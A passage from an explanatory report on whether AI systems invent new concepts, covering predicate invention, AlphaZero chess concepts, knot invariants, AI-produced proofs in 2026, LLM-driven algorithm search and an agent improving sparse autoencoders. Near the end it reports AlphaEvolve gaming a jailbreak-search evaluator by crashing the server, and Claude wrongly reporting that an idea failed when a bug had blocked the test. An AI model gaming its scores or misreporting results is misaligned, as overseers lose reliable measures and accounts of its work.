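These contain seven literals. The invented predicate means "parent", though only a person reading the rules would give it that name.

*Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021) gives a formal definition. Let $B$ be the background, $E^+$ and $E^-$ the positive and negative examples, $H$ the rules found, and $ps$ the set of predicate symbols in a program. Then $H$ contains an invented predicate if

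$$ps(H) \setminus ps(B \cup E^+ \cup E^-) \neq \emptyset$$

The rules use at least one symbol that does not appear in the input. The invention counts as useful if it allows a solution with fewer literals than any solution without it, as "parent" does. This is close to the minimum description length standard that Sharkey favours for judging units in neural networks.

For years, predicate invention gave poor results. *Theory reconstruction* (2016) says that some older methods tended to produce too many predicates, many of them useless. The survey *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021) explains that it is unclear how many arguments a new predicate should have or in what order. *Turning 30* (2020) reports that popular systems did not support predicate invention before a new approach, used in the system Metagol, revived interest in it.

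Many of the newer systems rely on metarules, which are templates such as "P(A, B) is true if Q(A, C) and R(C, B) are true". The program can choose what P, Q and R stand for, but a person has usually chosen the templates, so the program can invent a new symbol only if its definition fits one of them. *Turning 30* also describes ALPs, which resembles a sparse autoencoder. It learns one logic program that rewrites the data using a smaller set of invented predicates and another that reconstructs the data from them. The invented predicates improved results on later tasks that were not used to invent them.

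### Variables learned from observations

Neural networks can find useful physical variables without a person naming them first. In 2020 Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network with a narrow middle layer. The network had to summarise observations of a system in a few numbers, then answer questions about the system using only those numbers. In one test, they gave it simulated directions of the sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict later directions. The two numbers it was allowed turned out to encode the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the sun. BACON's users had to make this change to a sun-centred view themselves before they could give the program D.

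However, the researchers chose the angles as input, allowed only two numbers, and required each number to change by a constant amount at every time step. If planets move in circles at constant speed, a sun-centred description meets that requirement and an Earth-centred one does not. The researchers also had to compare the two numbers with known angles to find out what the two numbers meant.

In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues started from video instead. Their method first estimated how many variables a moving system needs, then trained a network to compress the frames into that many numbers and predict what came next. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, needs two angles and two speeds, and the method estimated about 4.7 variables. The learned numbers were good enough for prediction, but the researchers could match them only partly to the angles and speeds in textbooks. For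 a fire or a lava lamp, there was no standard list of variables to compare them with.

Both methods are less open to the objection that Chalmers and colleagues made against BACON, because nobody chose the variables. But their designers decided that a good description is a short list of numbers. Similarly, an SAE learns its latents, but a person chose what form a latent takes. To invent a new unit of analysis, a program would have to propose a new category, not just find new latents, predicates or variables within an existing one.

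### What carries over to language-model agents

A language model has a far larger vocabulary than any of these programs had, and nobody chose that vocabulary for the task. An agent looking at activations for the days of the week can try clusters, a tree, a circle or seven positions on a wheel, even if no one has listed these options for it. The objection to BACON therefore applies much less to such an agent. But it is also hard to credit the agent with a rediscovery, since one that arrives at Kepler's law may only be remembering it.

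Lenat's explanation of AM also needs some adjustment for language models. AM edited code without regard to meaning, so it depended on useful ideas being short. A language model can make longer edits that work. But the starting code probably still matters. An agent that improves an SAE training script step by step will tend to find new versions of the SAE, and perhaps the transcoder, long before it finds anything like a parameter component, which requires a new objective and a way to test deletions.

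A person can also choose the representation through the agent's tools. If the only tool takes a latent's number and returns the passages that activate it, the agent starts in much the same position as BACON, which was given columns for D and P. A practical response to Ritchie and Hanna's complaint would be to publish the prompts, tools and starting code along with the result.

Lenat also warned that a discovery program that experiments on a simulation of Newtonian physics might find Newton's laws or an equivalent form of them, but cannot find Einstein's. An agent has the same problem if it can experiment only on a copy of a neural network that has transcoders in place of the MLPs, because it cannot discover anything that the transcoders left out. An agent that experiments directly on the network avoids this problem.

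## Concepts that machines found in games and mathematics

BACON and AM mostly rediscovered what people already knew, but more recent programs have surpassed people. Chess programs have beaten world champions since the 1990s, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in 2026 language models began to settle open problems in mathematics. These systems have clearly produced new results, meaning particular answers such as a strong move in one position or a proof of one statement. It is harder to tell whether they have produced new concepts, meaning ideas that people can apply beyond the cases that produced them.

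AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee surprised him and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The move by itself is a result, but it would become a concept if someone could describe which other positions call for the same kind of move and use that description to find good moves in them.

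### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's outcome. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations, called lines, and chooses the most promising one.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They treated a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 such functions and took others from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written rules for scoring positions. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe, which predicts the concept's value from a weighted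 sum of activations. They did this for every layer and at many stages of training.

The probes recovered many of the concepts, at least in part. Accuracy was often low until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, it rose quickly with depth and levelled off after about the tenth of the network's 20 layers. Probes on the untrained network generally did badly, so the scores distinguish a trained network from a random one, which the SAE scores that Heap and colleagues examined often failed to do.

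This method cannot find a concept nobody has thought of, because a person has to write the function first. It can only show where a human function fits badly. For example, the probe for Stockfish's overall score made very large errors in some positions. In 12 of them, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network was looking ahead, whereas Stockfish's formula scores the board as it stands.

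Other chess networks may move further from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers do so with only 50% to 65% accuracy. They call the deeper representations "alien". But a failed probe doesn't establish that the network has new concepts. The linear probes on the Othello network, for instance, failed only because of how the researchers had labelled the pieces.

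### Extracting concepts that people lacked

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts without starting from human ones. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a vector $v$ in the activations of one layer.

To find a vector, they compare the line that AlphaZero's search chose with a worse line that it rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the layer's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of the rejected one. They look for

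$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

The constraints require the concept to be at least as present in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. If the plan's purpose is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The optimisation minimises the sum of the absolute values in $v$, which favours a vector that uses few neurons.

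Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the differences between their activations in the chosen line and the rejected line are (2, 1) after one move and (1, −0.5) after two. A vector of zeros satisfies the constraints as written, so assume that the chosen line's dot product with $v$ must exceed the rejected line's by at least 1 at each step. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is then $v = (1, 0)$. It ignores the second neuron, which is more active in the chosen line at one step and in the rejected line at the other. Schut and colleagues used several rejected lines for each position to reduce the number of vectors that fit by accident.

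Researchers used two methods to focus their search for new concepts in AlphaZero. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because whatever separated the versions must have developed late in training. They also compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The counts for the raw inputs were nearly equal, at 728 and 730, so greater variety in AlphaZero's positions doesn't seem to explain the gap.

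Most candidate vectors were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, they chose as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others, and they trained a control student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

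Students who trained on a concept's positions improved much more than the controls. But they also improved more than the controls on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions taken from human games, and then from the same number taken from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter is a reasonable proxy for novelty, but it measures how AlphaZero's network represents human games, so it could pass an idea that grandmasters know but that rarely comes up in recorded games.

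Researchers tested AlphaZero's chess concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. The grandmasters first tried puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

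| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters' performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes that fit these counts and add up to 11 imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although the student networks had such a control. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

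One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. Several moves later, White gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which is normally a bad trade. It works here only because the advanced pawn has exposed Black's king, and without that pawn move White would have a lost position.

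In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both puzzles at first, and went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles on the concept to 2 of 4 after studying it. But Schut and colleagues say it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims while improving the placement of one's pieces, and warn that this may not capture it. They also note that any description in ordinary words will resemble existing ideas, so a new concept may need a new word.

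This is the best evidence here that a machine had concepts that people lacked and could learn. Many of these concepts combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual principles, so in Boden's scheme they look more like combination than transformation. AlphaZero also did not invent a unit of analysis, because Schut and colleagues assumed from the start that each concept was a direction. They acknowledge that they could have missed concepts that take another form.

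### New moves in Go

The evidence from Go covers far more games, but it concerns moves rather than concepts. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion game patterns and compare the win rates after human decisions with those after the program's choices. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

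The programs probably caused much of the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, cites Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of play was fairly stable until an open-source program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army who had no access to such a program did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

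These figures don't show whether the players had learned ideas or memorised moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo-like program much more often since 2017. A professional who copied the program's reply to a common opening would add a new move to the count without learning a concept. The chess study tested for learning better because its final puzzles were new to the grandmasters. Shin and colleagues claim only that the programs may have prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

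### A new quantity for knots

A neural network has helped mathematicians arrive at a new definition. A knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number. The space around many knots also has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, which gives other invariants such as the volume of that space.

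In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a list of its geometric invariants. It did far better than chance, so the geometry evidently carried information about the signature. They then measured how sensitive the predictions were to each input, and three numbers stood out. All three describe the cusp, which is the region of the space nearest the knot. Two of them form a complex number $\mu$, which gives the distance and direction of a trip once around the strand. The third, $\lambda$, does the same for a trip along the whole length of the knot. The researchers combined them into one quantity, the natural slope:

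$$\text{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

For example, if $\lambda = 8$ and $\mu = 1 + i$, then $\lambda/\mu = 4 - 4i$ and the slope is 4. The follow-up paper, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), proves that for some constant $c$,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature, vol is the volume, and inj is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space contains a very short loop. A slope of 4 therefore suggests a signature near 2, but the estimate is loose for knots with a large volume or a very short loop.

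The network found that a relationship existed. People supplied the list of invariants, as BACON's users supplied D and P, and they chose the formula, named it and proved the theorem. Writing out the definition in terms of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ loses almost nothing. The follow-up paper mentions that others had defined similar quantities, though none of their articles seems to connect hyperbolic geometry with the signature. The natural slope is valuable mainly because of the theorem, which the network could not have stated.

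### The proofs of 2026

Language models can state and prove theorems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal system, that such a flow can break down. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof and that another model spent 17 more hours on the Lean version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, had not accepted the proof when that article appeared.

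Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the AI's proof was correct, but they had learned little from its 166 pages and had not yet gained the concepts they had hoped for. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that deeper insight into the equations would probably give mathematicians new tools for understanding complicated flows.

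On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from about 4,000 problems, and that most followed one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

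Independent checking had barely begun. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by a new advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat the single-agent claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

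After a proof passes a Lean check, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in an article about ten earlier results from OpenAI. Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found the solutions in existing papers.

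A search of the coverage found no definition from the OpenAI manuscripts that other mathematicians now use. This is weak evidence that there are none, because the October manuscripts were only days or weeks old and few people can have read many of them. A long proof usually introduces its own definitions, and one of them may turn out to be useful elsewhere. This would be fairly easy to check, since a computer can trace which other Lean proofs rely on a given definition.

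The closest thing to a reused idea appears in Quanta Magazine's account of AI work on Erdős problems before August 2026. One proof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to its problem before, and within days mathematicians had solved other important problems with related techniques. The approach was therefore useful beyond the first problem, but the branch of mathematics already existed, and the new step was applying it to that problem.

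Mathematics benchmarks are weak evidence of whether AI systems can invent concepts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 open Erdős problems, which Thomas Bloom chose from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved 2 of the 68 (3%). Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the benchmark, later listed 17 as solved since the launch, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Every task starts with a conjecture that people have already stated in existing terms. A system that invented a valuable definition but settled none of the conjectures would score zero.

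### Judging a division of a network

AlphaZero could develop ideas that no grandmaster had because every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, and nobody had to approve the ideas along the way. A model that writes proofs in Lean also gets a clear result for each proof, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depend on an automatic score to search for better algorithms. Researchers who divide a neural network into parts have no comparable test. They chose scores such as reconstruction error and sparsity themselves, and to use them they must first assume what kind of part to look for.

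Researchers can still test a claim about one part by deleting it, but such tests don't settle which way of dividing the network is right. Mathematics is a closer comparison than chess. Lean can check a theorem about the natural slope, but not whether the slope was worth defining. Mathematicians judge that by what the definition lets them prove. A new unit of analysis has to be judged in much the same way, by the predictions it allows.

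A researcher could measure this with a test based on the teachability filter. One language model would get a description of a network in the proposed unit, and another would get an equally long description in an established unit. Both would then predict how the network responds to new inputs and to deletions that weren't used in designing either unit. As in the chess study, a third model given a description of random parts would show how much of the gain came from extra practice. Nobody has to name the parts for this test, but someone still has to propose the unit and choose which predictions matter, and a different choice could favour a different unit.

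People also did all the work of extracting AlphaZero's concepts and trying to describe them. McGrath and colleagues warned in the 2021 preprint of their study that interpretability would be limited if strong networks' representations bore no resemblance to human concepts. Unlike AlphaZero, a language-model agent can write, so it could define and name a unit itself. But the Navier–Stokes proof was also in writing, and mathematicians who trusted it still found it hard to learn from. Interpretability researchers would have less reason to struggle through a similar account of a new unit, because no checker could assure them beforehand that it was correct.

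## Language models searching over algorithms and training objectives

Lenat's program AM stalled when its definitions grew too long for small, blind edits to improve them. Since 2023 researchers have run similar searches in which a language model writes the edits, and some of the resulting algorithms beat the best published by people. In several of these searches, the model edits a training objective. Researchers created the transcoder by changing an SAE's training target, so a search over objectives could in principle find a new unit of analysis.

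### The search loop

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe FunSearch. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a function that scores any candidate. FunSearch then repeats these steps:

1. It picks two programs from a database, favouring high-scoring and short ones.
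2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, as versions 0 and 1 of the same function, followed by the heading of an empty version 2.
3. A language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it. Programs that crash, run too long or give invalid output are thrown away.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score.

FunSearch divides its database into separate populations called islands, so one early success cannot take over the whole search. Periodically, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

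The main test was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two digits, {00, 01, 10, 11} is a cap set, but it would stop being one if 02 were added, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 0 in the first position and 3 in the second. Nobody knows how large a cap set can be for more than six digits.

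The researchers wrote most of the program, which goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. The language model wrote only the function that assigns priorities. The starting version gave every list the same priority, so the program took them in counting order, which for lists of eight digits produces a set of $2^8 = 256$. FunSearch found a function that produces a set of 512, larger than any found before.

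A related search improved a bound on how fast cap sets grow with $n$, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the winning function, noticed that it treated the digit positions very symmetrically, and used this symmetry to construct much larger examples. The search happened to produce a symmetric program, but people identified symmetry as the useful idea. Boden's evolved radio was a similar case.

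*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a more capable successor to FunSearch. FunSearch changed one function of up to about 20 lines and needed around a million samples from the language model. AlphaEvolve can change whole files, spend hours on each evaluation and optimise several scores at once, and it needs only thousands of samples. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

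AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The ordinary method uses 64 multiplications of single numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. It started from a standard training program that fits a multiplication scheme by gradient descent, and edited the optimiser, the starting values and the loss. One addition to the loss pushed the numbers in the scheme towards integers and half-integers. The evaluator scored each resulting scheme by its number of multiplications, and this measure stayed the same throughout.

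In this example, AlphaEvolve could rewrite the loss that a candidate program minimises (the inner objective) but not the evaluator's score for that program (the outer objective). An overview diagram in the AlphaEvolve paper divides the work the same way, with the human defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve working out "How?".

People also choose what the search varies. Novikov and colleagues could have AlphaEvolve write a solution directly, a program that constructs one, or a program that searches for one, and they found that the best choice depended on the problem. Here again, the user solves the representation problem before the search begins. Novikov and colleagues also list the need for an automatic score as a limitation, because it rules out tasks that require manual experiments.

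The user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and writing a good one can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

### Searching over losses and learning rules

Other projects have searched mainly for the inner objective. The review *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes an early example, Eureka, in which a language model wrote reward functions for training simulated robots. The researchers used simulations to measure outcomes such as how long a robot stayed upright. The model's reward functions outperformed expert-written ones on a large majority of the tasks.

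Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, searched for a better way to train language models on human preferences. The data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. Training starts from a reference model, and the existing methods depend on how far the new model has moved towards the preferred response $y_w$ and away from the rejected one $y_l$:

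$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to a response. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, $\rho = 2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. DPO, a popular method, uses the loss $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho})$, where $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls from 0.69 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.22 at $\rho = 1.39$.

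GPT-4 proposed about 100 alternatives to this loss, written as code. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each one, scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, and gave the score back to GPT-4 before its next proposal. They named their favourite result DiscoPOP:

$$(1 - w)\log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho}) + w\,e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad w = \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)$$

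The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ sets how sharply it rises. DiscoPOP therefore behaves like DPO when the model favours the rejected response, and like an exponential loss when it favours the preferred one. Both losses already existed, but the blend was new and is unusual because it isn't convex.

| Loss | MT-Bench, used in the search (out of 10) | Wins against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
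|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23% |
| Best loss on MT-Bench | 7.978 | 10.68% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21% |

The loss with the highest search score did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, which the search did not use. DiscoPOP ranked sixth by search score among the seven discovered losses listed. The researchers picked it after seeing how all seven did on other tasks, so its results on those tasks slightly overstate its performance. After a correction for AlpacaEval's bias towards long answers, DiscoPOP won 14.78% of comparisons with GPT-4, against 14.73% for an official DPO model and 12.81% for the researchers' own DPO run. At best, DiscoPOP improves on DPO only in some comparisons.

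Lu and colleagues say that using code removes the need for a carefully designed search space. But every candidate had to take the same four log-probabilities for each pair of responses and return one number, so GPT-4 could not propose a method that used, for example, the model's activations or a third response. Within that limit, its proposals were what one would expect from a competent researcher. In a small trial on image classification, it tried a known variation of the standard loss, tuned it, switched to a squared error, and then combined the two.

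The outer score can come from a task other than the final one. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts DiscoPOP with its own approach, which optimises a loss on simulated physical control tasks and then transfers it to language models. Each evaluation takes less compute this way, but the loss may not transfer well.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system that comes closer to inventing a new quantity. Most reinforcement-learning rules designed by people have the program predict future reward as an intermediate step. In this system, a neural network supplied the rule. It determined how a population of game-playing programs updated their behaviour, along with some extra predictions whose subject nobody had specified. The researchers adjusted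 the network according to how much reward the programs went on to earn. The learned rule beat rules designed by people on the Atari games used to find it, and also did well on games it had not been developed on.

The search here was gradient descent on a network's weights, with no language model involved. The researchers decided that each prediction would be a list of numbers attached to a situation or an action, as Iten and colleagues had decided the form of their physical variables. The network could give the numbers whatever meaning helped because the game's score, as with AlphaZero, did not restrict what they meant. A loss for preference training can be scored from outside in a similar way, since a judge can compare two models' answers without knowing how the models were trained.

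### Gains from noise

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve on probes that read a network's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from an attention probe, which takes a weighted average of evidence over all the tokens in a prompt. In prompts of up to a million tokens, a short harmful request has little effect on this average, and the probe missed 88% of attacks.

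AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. The final one missed 5% of the long attacks, and the overall weighted error on the test data fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. Both of the AlphaEvolve designs that the researchers kept replaced the average with something close to a maximum, which keeps the strongest evidence wherever it appears. The researchers had also designed probes around this idea, and their preferred one had an error of 2.64%. It beat AlphaEvolve's in 51% of resamples of the results, so there was no detectable difference between the two.

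They also warn that some of AlphaEvolve's apparent progress came from chance. A probe's score depends on the random numbers used to start its training, so a search that keeps the best score also favors lucky starts. They attribute a large early improvement to "climbing randomness", and the improvements on test data were smaller than those in the search scores.

Suppose all 2,500 designs were equally good, and luck moved each score by a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The best of 2,500 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about 1 point above the average by luck alone. Averaging the scores from four training runs per design would halve the standard deviation and reduce this false gain to about 0.5 points. Kramár and colleagues did reduce the noise by training each design several times.

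In another search, AlphaEvolve looked for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It wrote prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successes. The researchers changed the metric, much as Lenat had to stop a EURISKO heuristic from inflating its own score. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with small runs and tracking scores that the search does not optimise.

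### Claude Opus 4.6 and sparse autoencoders

The best test so far of this kind of search on a unit of analysis used a synthetic benchmark. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activation vectors from 16,384 features that they chose. Each feature has a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space, and each vector is a sum of the directions of about 34 active features. Some features tend to occur together, and most belong to a hierarchy, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

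They train SAEs with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, since they expect the same to be true of SAEs on real language models. They then match each latent to the feature whose direction is closest and compute two scores. The F1 score combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). A latent with precision 0.9 and recall 0.8 has an F1 of

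$$\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 0.85$$

The second score, MCC, measures alignment by pairing latents and features one to one and averaging the cosine similarity between their directions, so a perfect set of latents scores 1. The best existing type, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Classifiers trained on the correct labels, one per feature, averaged an F1 of 0.97.

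*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Chanin gave the benchmark to Claude Opus 4.6. He wrote a task file and ran Claude in a loop, telling it each time to follow the file. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained SAEs for about 20 minutes each, and wrote a report that later rounds could read. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and reached 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. Alignment rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

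Chanin lists the five changes behind the gains and where each came from. The last column shows where each change falls on the scale of research moves described earlier.

| Change | Where it came from | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more active latents early in training, then reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted | Tuning |
| Block some training signals between the nested dictionaries | An option in Chanin's code, which he also hinted at | Tuning |
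| Refine the encoder's answer with a second pass (LISTA) | Claude, from a 2010 paper | Combining known methods |
| Give slightly more weight to badly reconstructed examples | Claude, from a recent SAE paper | Changing what is optimised |
| Order latents by how often they fire | Chanin's idea, which Claude carried out | Combining known methods |

An ordinary SAE encoder computes all the latents at once, so an active feature can make a latent with an overlapping direction fire by mistake. The LISTA encoder starts with the same computation, then makes a second pass to correct it. It reconstructs the activation from the first estimate, subtracts the reconstruction from the original, runs the encoder on the difference, and adds 0.3 times the result to the latents.

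For example, take two latents with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose only the first feature is present, at strength 1. Projecting the input onto each direction gives first estimates of 1 and 0.6, where the 0.6 is an error caused by the overlap between the directions. The rebuilt vector is $(1.36, 0.48)$, so the true vector minus the rebuilt one is $(-0.36, -0.48)$. Projecting this difference onto the two directions gives $-0.36$ and $-0.6$. Adding 0.3 times these values to the first estimates gives 0.89 and 0.42. If latents need at least 0.5 to stay on, the correction turns off the second latent and keeps the first.

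Chanin had not heard of LISTA and says he would not have thought of using it this way, but he thinks it would be obvious to try for anyone who knew both SAEs and older work on dictionary learning. A researcher who had worked on the Gemini probes said that people working on SAEs already knew such algorithms in 2024, and that his group had used a related one. So the idea was new to Chanin, and possibly in its details, but other interpretability researchers had come close to it. Claude's contribution was to find an old method and show that one partial step works better on this benchmark than many steps. Taking many steps made the SAE reconstruct activations more closely but match the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen the same pattern in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one by one.

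The experiment also showed weaknesses in how Claude did research. In one round, a bug in Claude's code kept it from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It corrected the mistake after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Claude also kept building on the first changes that helped and needed prompting to try something very different. Chanin suspects this happened because Claude was reading its own earlier reports.

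The gains have not yet carried over to real language models. Chanin tried the changes on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs trained on language models, but its scores are noisy and sometimes conflict. He estimates that testing one change properly could easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. The second pass seemed to break the SAEs at the strength that worked best on synthetic data, and at lower strengths he could not tell its effect from noise. He thinks ordering latents by frequency is almost certainly an improvement but has not proved it.

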